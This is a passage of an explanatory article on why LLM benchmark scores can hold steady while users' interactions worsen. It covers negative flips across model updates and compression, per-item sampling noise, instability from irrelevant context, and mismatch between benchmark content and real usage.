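# Why LLM Benchmark Accuracy Can Stay Stable While Users' Interactions Get Worse

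## What a benchmark score measures and what a user goes through

A benchmark is a standard test for a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the replies, and the result is usually the share the model got right. Companies publish these scores with new models, customers compare them, and engineers check them before changing a product. Users take no part in the test. They bring their own tasks, exchange a series of requests and replies with the model, and may or may not end up with what they needed. The benchmark score can stay steady for months while users need more attempts, meet more failures and lose trust.

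### From items to an average

Without a benchmark, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, someone asks a model a few science or mathematics questions and forms an impression. Researchers prefer public benchmarks because anyone can repeat the measurement and test two versions of a model on the same questions.

A question or task in a benchmark is called an item. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (Singha, Aboah Boateng and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 618 items built at Microsoft, each about a spreadsheet formula that fails. An item contains a small table, the broken formula, a request in a user's words, and a corrected formula as the reference. The model gets one attempt per item. The evaluator sends it the broken formula, the request and part of the table in a single call, then runs the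 formula it returns. The evaluator marks the item correct if that formula's output exactly matches the reference's output.

The evaluation is automated, which in NAAIMES's guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) means that no person marks the individual replies. NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for testing AI. A program can compare columns of numbers but not pieces of advice, so for open-ended replies evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies. NAAIMES tells evaluators to check the judge against human markers on a sample, because the judge can be wrong. The one Singha and colleagues used to screen their items accepted a table with the word "Three" in a column of unit prices, which the human annotators rejected.

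This kind of test is called an offline evaluation because it runs on stored questions, without real users. Production traffic is the requests that users send to the deployed product.

With *n* items, and *y*ᵢ equal to 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly and 0 if it does not, the headline number is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

Aggregate accuracy is the share of all test questions that a model answers correctly. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so careful evaluators ask each question several times and replace its right-or-wrong score, *y*ᵢ, with the fraction of correct replies.

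Every item has the same weight in that sum. In the Microsoft set the weight is 1/618, or about 0.16 of a percentage point, regardless of how many people run into that error. *A* also depends only on the total, so very different patterns of success can give the same value. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but the questions differed a good deal from each other. On the arguments, the models were less consistent on any one question, and the questions differed less from each other. A user would therefore see some table problems fail nearly every time, whereas an argument that the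 model misjudged once might come out right on another attempt.

NIST also separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the particular items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only some of those questions. Inferring from either one that people will get their work done requires assuming that success on the items goes with success at the work. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on LLM benchmarks, warns that when this link is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that is useful to organizations short of time or expertise but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. NAAIMES calls mean accuracy insufficient on its own.

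### A formula fixed over four turns

An invented but ordinary example shows what a benchmark score doesn't measure. A bookkeeper has a sheet of orders and a price list in the same workbook. Her formula `=VLOOKUP(A2,Prices!A:C,3,FALSE)` should find the product code from cell A2 in the price list and return the price from the third column. In half the rows it returns #N/A, Excel's code for "no match", because the product codes in those rows have an invisible space at the end, left over from another system. Not knowing this, she pastes the formula into a chat assistant, writes that half her rows say #N/A, and asks for a fix.

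The reply wraps her formula in a function that shows "Not found" instead of the error, but the prices are still missing. She writes back that she can see the prices in the list. The assistant then offers three possible causes, each with its own formula. One is right, but she tries another, meant for numbers that Excel stores as text, and every row shows a new error. When she reports this, the assistant replaces VLOOKUP with two other functions but points them at the wrong column, so suppliers' names appear where the prices should be. In her fourth message, she pastes two of the codes and asks for her original formula with as little changed as possible. The assistant replies with `=VLOOKUP(TRIM(A2),Prices!A:C,3,FALSE)`, which works because TRIM removes the stray space. She no longer trusts the assistant, so she compares a dozen prices with the list by hand before copying the formula down.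 By then she has spent twenty minutes on the problem.

A turn is one of her messages together with the model's reply. A session is all the turns a user spends on one task, so hers has four. Her user effort is the trying, rewording, waiting and checking.

A benchmark would keep very little of this exchange. Singha and colleagues took their first examples from MrExcel, a forum where people like the bookkeeper ask for help, and then cleaned them. Only a third passed the first round of checks. Reviewers made some requests more explicit, replaced some formulas, and deleted examples that were too ambiguous or too trivial. This was reasonable, because a benchmark item needs one right answer and a vague request has several. The bookkeeper's first message is vague in this way, so reviewers would have either deleted it or rewritten it to say that the codes are in the list and the price must appear.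 Given the rewritten request, a model might have produced the TRIM formula at the first attempt. In one published item, the reference answer is a formula that returns "Not Found" when the lookup finds nothing, so a reply like the first one the bookkeeper received would count as correct there.

| Part of the session | In a single-reply benchmark |
|---|---|
| Whether a formula gives the right prices | Recorded, by comparison with the reference |
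| The vague first request | Absent: reviewers reword or delete such requests |
| The wrong column in turn 3 | Absent: the item ends after one reply |
| The choice among three formulas | Absent: no person does the choosing |
| Twenty minutes of trying and checking | Absent: a correct item counts 1 at any cost |
| The chat product's own instructions and settings | Absent: the test goes to the model directly |

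The 618 items are machine-written variations on 59 cleaned forum examples, and they are easier than the originals. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, matched the reference on 80% of the variations and 41% of the forum examples. The model and type of task were the same in both cases, so the 39-point gap comes entirely from the choice of items.

A four-turn conversation is not unusual. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación et al., 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, along with each student's account of the purpose and outcome. Students had to, or chose to, write at least one follow-up in 61.5% of the conversations, and in 80% of those about coding and debugging. Conversations that students considered failures averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. One student complained of getting entirely new commands when the old ones only needed adjusting, as happened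 in the bookkeeper's third turn. The students picked which conversations to submit, so these are not rates for ChatGPT use in general, and a hard task will produce both long conversations and failures whatever the model does. Still, the association is evidence against treating a long conversation as a sign of interest.

In the dialogues of *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of user experience, the main complaints are wordy replies, misread intentions and unfinished tasks, which account for 63.8% of instances. Factual errors account for 6.8%. Users tried to rescue the exchange themselves in 39.7% of instances. Only one of the bookkeeper's three bad turns, the wrong column, was the kind of error that a reference answer catches cleanly. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* that a system can complete a task and still give the user a poor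 experience, and that long waits alone can erode trust. They compare testing the bare model to examining an engine, and testing the system built on it to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions. In *From Performance to Purpose*, Levinson and Feldman (2026) propose judging whether a model is useful across four domains, of which performance is one and the others are interaction, operations and governance.

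Some benchmarks continue past one reply. Older dialogue benchmarks last one to three turns, compared with an average of 5.29 in the user logs behind Hong, Zeng and colleagues' *UXBench* (2026). *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a growing number of newer, longer benchmarks that use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. These come closer to a real session, but how close depends on whether the simulated user reacts to the model's replies. The bookkeeper's third message, for example, makes sense only as an answer to the second reply she got. In *TurnFlow* (2026), scores were 7.0 points higher when a template delivered the user's information on schedule than when a simulated user supplied it in conversation. Replaying turns that had originally answered a different model also shifted the results, sometimes up and sometimes down.

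### A gap and a decline

Discussions of benchmarks and users often claim both a gap and a decline. There is a gap when scores are high but interactions are poor, and a decline when scores hold steady while interactions get worse. If the bookkeeper needs four turns in September with a model that scores 90% on formula repair, there is a gap. If she needed only two in March, when the model also scored 90%, there has also been a decline.

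*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at a single point in time. Identical prompts were sent through the API, the programming interface that evaluators normally use, and through the chat website that most people use. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The providers do not disclose exactly which model version answers on the website, so different versions could explain part of the gap, though the cause hardly matters to users. Every prompt went into a fresh chat and got one reply, so the comparison covers the chat product but not longer conversations.

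Other studies examine what happens when people use the models. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had people work through 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark by talking to a model, and found that the model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of person and model together. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three models or to a control group, and scored their decisions about medical scenarios against those of physicians. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, gathered 28 cases in which systems tested well but were disappointing in use. These cases show that such gaps occur, but not how common they are, and some involve older prediction systems, such as a hospital's sepsis alarm, rather than language models.

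None of this shows a decline, which would require measuring both the score and the users' experience at two dates. A gap of 3.4 points in 2026 might have been six points the year before, in which case users have been doing better.

Measuring how a change of model affects a benchmark score is laborious but straightforward. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave the same 900 items to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times per item. They changed only the model's name in the requests, so any reliable change in the results comes from the model. But their study included no users, and users also change over time. They try harder tasks as they get used to a tool, newcomers join them, and expectations rise. The standard remedy is an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and others the old during the same weeks and compares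 how the two groups behave. If users are assigned at random, a difference in turns per task or abandoned sessions that is larger than chance would produce comes from the version. Outsiders cannot run such a test on production traffic, which is one reason there is less public evidence that interactions decline over time than that benchmark scores differ from users' experience. Much of the evidence for declines comes from companies' own accounts, such as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Both cover periods when users complained of worse replies and the company's evaluations did not at first detect the fault.

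A benchmark score can differ from a user's experience for seven reasons. The average can stay the same while scores on individual items rise and fall. The benchmark may not include the kind of request the bookkeeper made. The product around the model has its own instructions, settings and faults. The model can lose track in turn 3 of something the user said in turn 1. The user can pick the wrong formula from a reply that also contains the right one. The formula for *A* doesn't include the user's effort. Finally, the grader, whether a program, an LLM judge or a thumbs-up button, can pass a reply that the user can't use.

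## How gains and losses cancel inside an average

Suppose a company runs the same *n* items on the old and new versions of a model, with one reply per item. The versions agree on most items, either because both are right or because both are wrong. On the others, the new version gains *G* items, which only it gets right, and loses *L* items, which only the old version gets right. Each lost item is a negative flip. Items on which the versions agree add the same amount to both scores, so the change in aggregate accuracy is

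$$A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{old}}=\frac{G-L}{n}$$

If the score hasn't moved, *G* equals *L*, but both could be small or both could be large. Take a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which the old version gets 800 right, and four possible updates:

| Update | Right in both | Lost | Gained | Wrong in both | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 795 | 5 | 5 | 195 | 80% |
| B | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
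| C | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 80% |
| D | 700 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 82% |

Someone who sees only the scores can't tell A, B and C apart and would prefer D, although D breaks twenty times as many items as A.

Update C is the extreme case, because the old version left only 200 items to gain. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove the general limits. If both versions have accuracy α, the share of items that both get right can be anything from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. The lost share therefore satisfies

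$$0\le \frac{L}{n}\le \min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

If two versions of a model both score 60% on a benchmark, they may both be right on as few as 20% of the items. In that case, 40% of the items went from right to wrong after the update, and another 40% went from wrong to right. If both versions score 95%, at most 5% of the items can have gone from right to wrong. When a benchmark is nearly solved and its score is stable, few losses among its own items can therefore go unnoticed.

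### Large losses behind a flat score

Researchers in image recognition were counting negative flips, items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, in 2021. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to models that generate text in *MUSCLE*. For each task, they trained an adapter, a small add-on to a general model, then replaced the general model with its successor and trained a new adapter in the same way. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. Negative flips made up 10.27% of all items, so gains must have made up about 10.44%. When Phi 1.5 replaced the much weaker Phi 1, accuracy more than doubled and negative flips made up only 2.47%. Across the updates, smaller improvements in accuracy generally came with more negative flips.

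Their remedy, also called MUSCLE, was to train the new adapter further, steering it towards the old version's predictions wherever it got the next piece of text wrong and towards the new version's everywhere else. This removed 40% of the negative flips in the Llama update, and accuracy rose to 79.53%. In that case, at least, the gains did not depend on those losses. The method achieved much less when the two versions were far apart, as with Phi 1 and Phi 1.5.

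Personalized models can show a similar loss. In one experiment, *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personal models on phones, moved 19 users' film-tagging models to a newer base model and retrained each on its owner's data. Average accuracy changed by 0.1 points, but the new models got wrong 18% of the items the old ones had got right. Calculated the same way, as a share of only the items the old model got right, the Llama loss would be about 14% instead of 10.27%.

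Answers can also flip when a model is compressed rather than retrained. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing each of its internal numbers in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, and developers usually check it by confirming that accuracy holds. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with the originals question by question on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An 8-bit version of Yi-6b had the same accuracy as the original to two decimal places, yet 3.62% of its answers had changed between right and wrong, half in each direction. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70b scored 0.78 points lower than the original because about 3.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 2.4% changed from wrong to right.

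Compression can correct about as many of a model's answers as it spoils, and this cancellation is partly systematic. On a four-option question, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes would become right only a third of the time if the other three options were equally likely. Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by how close each decision was. When the original Llama model was right, its first choice led its second by an average of 0.758 in probability, compared with 0.434 when it was wrong. Small disturbances overturn close decisions more easily, and compression changed 5.0% of the right answers but 13.2% of the wrong ones. The paper's figures also imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right, since the other options are not equally likely.

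Two later studies fit this explanation. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86% of the flips in each of four compressed versions. One 4-bit version still flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original had been at least 90% confident. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B used to judge which of two replies was better. Compression changed 6.37% of its decisions, with 94 changes in one direction and 96 in the other, and accuracy moved by 0.07 points.

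### Why one reply per item is not enough

Chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so each item has a pass probability: the chance that the model answers it correctly, estimated from repeated replies. If an item has pass probability *p* under both versions, the chance that the old version happens to succeed and the new one happens to fail is

$$p(1-p)$$

If a model has a 0.6 probability of answering an item correctly each time, it will answer correctly and then incorrectly (a negative flip) 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). A test with one reply per item will therefore show negative flips even if the company has changed nothing. It will also miss real declines, since an item whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 will show a negative flip only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

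Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured both errors on small open models, each of which answered 2,000 multiple-choice items ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the items got reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse, where "reliably" means by more than the variation between replies would explain. Cacioli also compared single replies generated with the randomness switched off. These differed on 329 items, 83 of which had not reliably changed, and showed no change on 179 of the 425 items that had. Switching off the randomness makes a test easier to repeat, but each result is still only right or wrong, so it can stay the same even when the pass probability falls substantially.

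Repeated sampling can also show that an update's apparent losses are weak evidence of real ones. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, performance appeared to get reliably worse on 12.7% of the items, but Cacioli shuffled the version labels and found that chance alone could produce that many apparent losses.

### Three GPT upgrades, fifty replies per item

Xu and Wu have the best evidence on commercial models. Their 900 items came from three benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. They chose these after trying eleven benchmarks and keeping those with many items that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. On the popular MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 trial items had such mixed results. They could have learned little about an upgrade from the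 other 28, because each model got a given item right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

For each item, they counted how many of each model's 50 replies were correct and applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good at the item. Testing hundreds of items produces some false alarms, so they used the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction to hold the expected share of false alarms among the flagged changes to 5%. They also required a shift of at least 20 percentage points, or ten of the 50 replies.

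As a check on the whole procedure, they pooled the 100 replies to each item, dealt them at random into two groups of 50, and ran the analysis again as if the groups were two versions. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95% of those runs not a single item counted as changed, so chance is a poor explanation for the real results:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
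|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
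| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In each of the nine comparisons, some items got reliably worse. The average rose in six of them, even though 4.4% to 8.3% of the items got worse. The 8.3% was for instruction following after the upgrade to GPT-5.5, where 25 of the 300 prompts declined while the average rose by 1.9 points. In the comparisons where the average fell, as many as 10.7% of the items improved.

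The size of the drop in instruction following between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how strict the marking is. IFBench has a strict score, which marks each reply as written, and a loose score, which ignores certain superficial differences in format. The strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Sol followed the substance of the instructions about as well as its predecessor but got the exact format wrong more often. A person reading the reply might never notice these errors, but a program that expects a fixed format may stop working.

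Xu and Wu also tested what they would have found with one reply per item, by drawing one of the 50 at random for each model. Across the nine comparisons, the single draws gave 175 negative flips. About half of these (87) were on items that had reliably got worse, and eight were on items that had reliably got better. More than half of the 202 reliable declines did not show up as negative flips, because 105 produced no flip and ten produced a flip in the wrong direction.

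The percentages in the table would probably be lower on an ordinary workload, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many items whose scores could change. But their analysis doesn't count declines smaller than 20 points as reliable, however many there are.

### Flips without a new version

A model's answers can also shift when the model stays the same and only the text around the question changes. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random letter strings before benchmark questions, so that the added text held no information about the answer. Each model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each.

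Let $s_{i0}$ be the pass probability of item *i* on its own, and $s_{ij}$ its pass probability after irrelevant text *j*. With *M* texts, the average change for that item is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

The ordinary benchmark comparison averages these changes over all *N* items, so rises and falls cancel. Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

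$$\text{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the items that fell most. Put the items in order from the largest fall to the largest rise, write $\Delta_{(1)}, \Delta_{(2)},\dots$ for their changes in that order, and take the first *m*, which here is the worst tenth:

$$\text{WTD}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Suppose the scores on ten items change as follows: one falls by 50 points, one rises by 50 points and eight stay the same. The average change is zero, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

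Both measures come out above zero even if the text has no effect, because chance variation also has a size and a worst tenth. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much chance contributes by repeatedly splitting the replies given without the text, and then subtracted it. The correction is large. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw worst-tail figure was 20.6 points, of which they attributed 10.6 to chance. The corrected results for six of their eight models on that benchmark are:

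| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

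GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of cancellation. Its average did not change, but its pass probability on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models tested without reasoning, and its pass probability on its worst-affected tenth fell by at most 12.2 points on each of the study's four benchmarks. For Mistral-Large-3, the drop was 53.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The text did change some averages, raising Gemini's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowering DeepSeek's on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, by 5.9.

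Real requests come with earlier messages, pasted documents and instructions from the product, though rarely with 10,000 tokens of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found similar instability when they used random web pages or earlier, unrelated questions and answers instead of gibberish. Even ten tokens of gibberish had some effect. For GPT-5.4, the questions whose results changed after ten tokens were largely different from those whose results changed after 10,000, so a model that answers a question correctly after a short preamble may still get it wrong after a long one.

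These results come from models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning effort to low effort sharply reduced both measures. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. Raising the effort further did not always help, and some questions were still badly affected at the highest setting. Users of a model that reasons before replying are likely to see a smaller effect than the table suggests, but still some effect.

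### Can anyone predict which items will flip?

If a company could tell which requests an update would make worse, it could send those to the old version and use the new one for everything else. The questions themselves are of little use for predicting this. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the changes in one model were, on average, uncorrelated with the changes in another, and results on ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than results on clear ones. A model's own uncertainty somewhat predicted how much its results on a question would change, but barely predicted whether they would get better or worse.

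Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They looked for warning signs of negative flips in the models' internal workings. Some signs came from a single version, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, for instance by how much more likely the new version was than the old one to produce the new answer. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen item that had stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

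No sign identified flips well on every kind of test. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was the best guide, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro for the five updates between models of similar ability. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the two versions more often added useful information, though not for every update. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one. Low confidence from the old version identified flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but did little better than guessing on some of the programming tests, so flips were not simply the old version's hardest items.

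The good scores also depend on knowing which items the old version got right, which nobody knows for real requests. When Sheng and Lu did without this knowledge, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version. Because sending an item back also gives up any gain the new version had made on it, only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net improvement, of 1.8 points. That case was a small programming test, and they had picked the warning sign after seeing the results. They also identified flips from one reply per item, with randomness switched off, so some of the flips that the signs failed to predict may not have been lasting changes.

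### When balanced gains and losses matter

One can object that none of this harms anyone as long as the gains match the losses. Update B in the 1,000-item example breaks 100 items and repairs 100, so users as a group should succeed as often as before. Whether they do depends on which tasks they bring. If a fraction $w_i$ of a user's requests resembles item *i*, and $\Delta_i$ now stands for the change in that item's pass probability from the old version to the new one, the user's success rate changes by

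$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Delta_i$$

The benchmark weights every item equally. The objection holds for anyone whose own weights are unrelated to which items rose and which fell. A new user who has no habits yet and asks unrelated one-off questions nearly fits this description, and so loses nothing from update B and gains from update D. Dutta and colleagues accept that, for compressed models, accuracy may be enough if the real task closely resembles the benchmark. They add that flips are only a warning and may or may not lead to visible harm.

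A test by Dutta and colleagues suggests that the warning deserves attention when the real task differs from the benchmark. They gave the compressed models 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 70b scored 7.43 out of 10, and its 4-bit version scored 7.02, although compression had lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than a point. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the 4-bit version ignored instructions more often. For example, when asked to list only books published after 1980, it included one from 1954. Some of the smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers attributed to noise in the judging.

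The objection fails for people who have kept using a model for the tasks it did well and dropped the rest, because they now use it only for the 800 items that the old version got right. Update D raises the average by two points but lowers their success rate on those items from 100% to 87.5%. The 120 gains are all on tasks they no longer try. They may also trust the model less after the update.

Gains and losses also fail to cancel for a person whose tasks are all of one kind. In Cacioli's test, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where more items declined than improved. A physicist who asks mainly about physics would benefit little from the gains in other subjects.

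Workflows built on the old behaviour are the most exposed. If a procedure has five steps that the old version handled correctly, all of which must succeed, and update D breaks each one independently with a probability of 12.5%, the whole procedure has a 0.875⁵, or about 51%, chance of still working. New abilities elsewhere can't make up for a broken step. Echterhoff and colleagues treat even a change from one wrong answer to another as potentially harmful, because people also adapt to a model's mistakes. A user who always corrects the same error in the same place has to start checking again when the error moves.

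Prompts are part of such a workflow, because people adjust them until a particular model responds well. The bookkeeper who learned to paste in two product codes and ask for the smallest possible change to her formula tuned her request to the version she was using. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines what happens when the prompt stays the same and the model changes. It compares models' grades of how relevant a passage is to a search query with human grades. Between versions 3.1 and 3.5 of Gemini Flash Lite, exact agreement with the human grades rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. Even so, the newer version got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly.

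The same upgrade could even raise or lower agreement depending on the prompt. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% when the prompt asked for a grade directly, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% when the prompt had the model work through a list of questions. Yu and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a new version as a drop-in replacement, even within the same model family.

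Workflow owners can't always avoid the change by staying with the old version, because companies retire models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) measures how much code open-source developers changed when they had to switch. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed edits to a median of two files and six lines. Those built on a fine-tuned model, one given extra training for the task, needed edits to 14 files and 693 lines, because the extra training does not carry over to the replacement. The six-line median is some evidence that most upgrades are painless, but it leaves out the time spent finding out which replies have changed.

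Part of the harm is temporary. Once the owner of a workflow has retested it, rewritten the prompts that stopped working and tried some of the tasks that used to fail, the owner begins to benefit from the gains too. But the owner has already spent time on the retesting and rewriting, and the next upgrade will bring a different set of gains and losses.

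## Why a test set can miss the requests where quality fell

Gains can only cancel losses on items that are in the test. A benchmark also misses a decline when it has few or no items like the requests that got worse. To see how much this matters, sort requests into kinds, such as writing, factual questions and programming. Let $p_k$ be the model's success rate on kind *k*, $t_k$ that kind's share of the test, and $u_k$ its share of production traffic. The test score *T* and the users' success rate *U* are then

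$$T=\sum_k t_k\,p_k \qquad\qquad U=\sum_k u_k\,p_k$$

In the example below, the shares of use are roughly those of ChatGPT in mid-2025, without the smaller categories. The other figures are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of use | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 60% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Questions and advice | 30% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
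| Writing | 10% | 29% | 70% | 60% |
| Total, by share of test | | | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Total, by share of use | | | 77.7% | 74.9% |

The old version scores 85.0% on the test but succeeds with 77.7% of real requests, because the test consists mostly of the kinds of requests the model handles best. The update raises the test score by 0.2 points but lowers users' success rate by 2.8 points.

If $\Delta_k$ is the change in the success rate on kind *k*, the test's error about the change is

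$$\sum_k (t_k-u_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so this error is zero whenever quality changes by the same amount for every kind of request, even if the test's mix of requests is unrepresentative. An unrepresentative test mismeasures the effect of an update only if quality changed unevenly and the test has too many or too few of the requests where it changed most.

### What people ask for and what benchmarks contain

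In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, while writing and looking for information each made up about 24%. Over the whole year they studied, programming made up 4.2% and mathematical calculation 3%. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users gave the model a text to edit, criticise, translate or summarise.

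These shares come from one product. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, its product for longer tasks, by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and technical work about a sixth. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, its figures probably understate technical use because they leave out business accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool. A test made up mostly of programming problems may therefore suit a general chat assistant badly, even if it suits a programming tool quite well.

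The shares also change over time. In the year to mid-2025, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24%, looking for information rose from 14% to 24%, and technical help fell from 12% to about 5%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to the API and to specialised tools, and Anthropic (2026) describes coding tasks moving out of its chat product in a similar way. Requests to make, find or analyse images and other media reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after a new image model came out in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A test that matched real use in 2024 would no longer have matched it a year later. Users' overall success can fall even when no $p_k$ has changed, because people have started asking for things the model does less well.

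*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) lists the benchmarks that seven AI companies reported with their models. Most consisted of exam questions, mathematics problems or programming tasks. Miller and Tang then sorted the 100 most common work tasks in a set of four million Claude prompts by the abilities they require. Reviewing work, which means finding problems in something and suggesting improvements, was relevant to 58.9% of that use, but they found no widely adopted benchmark for it. They also found none for restructuring data, such as changing a list of references from one style to another.

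The 58.9% overstates the gap, though, because Miller and Tang count correcting errors in software as reviewing work, and several programming benchmarks test that. Their point holds better for someone who wants comments on the tone of an email. The bookkeeper's request is a borderline case. She wanted a correction to something she had written, but it was an Excel formula, and most of the programming benchmarks they examined use only Python.

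*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) measures both sets of shares for requests that include an image. It classifies 42,617 conversations from Microsoft's Copilot and 866 tasks from a catalogue of 253 benchmarks. For each kind of request, it divides the share of benchmark tasks by the share of conversations, which is $t_k/u_k$ in the notation above.

| What the request calls for | Share of conversations | Share of benchmark tasks | Ratio |
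|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what an image shows and reasoning about it | 8.1% | 25.2% | 3.12 |
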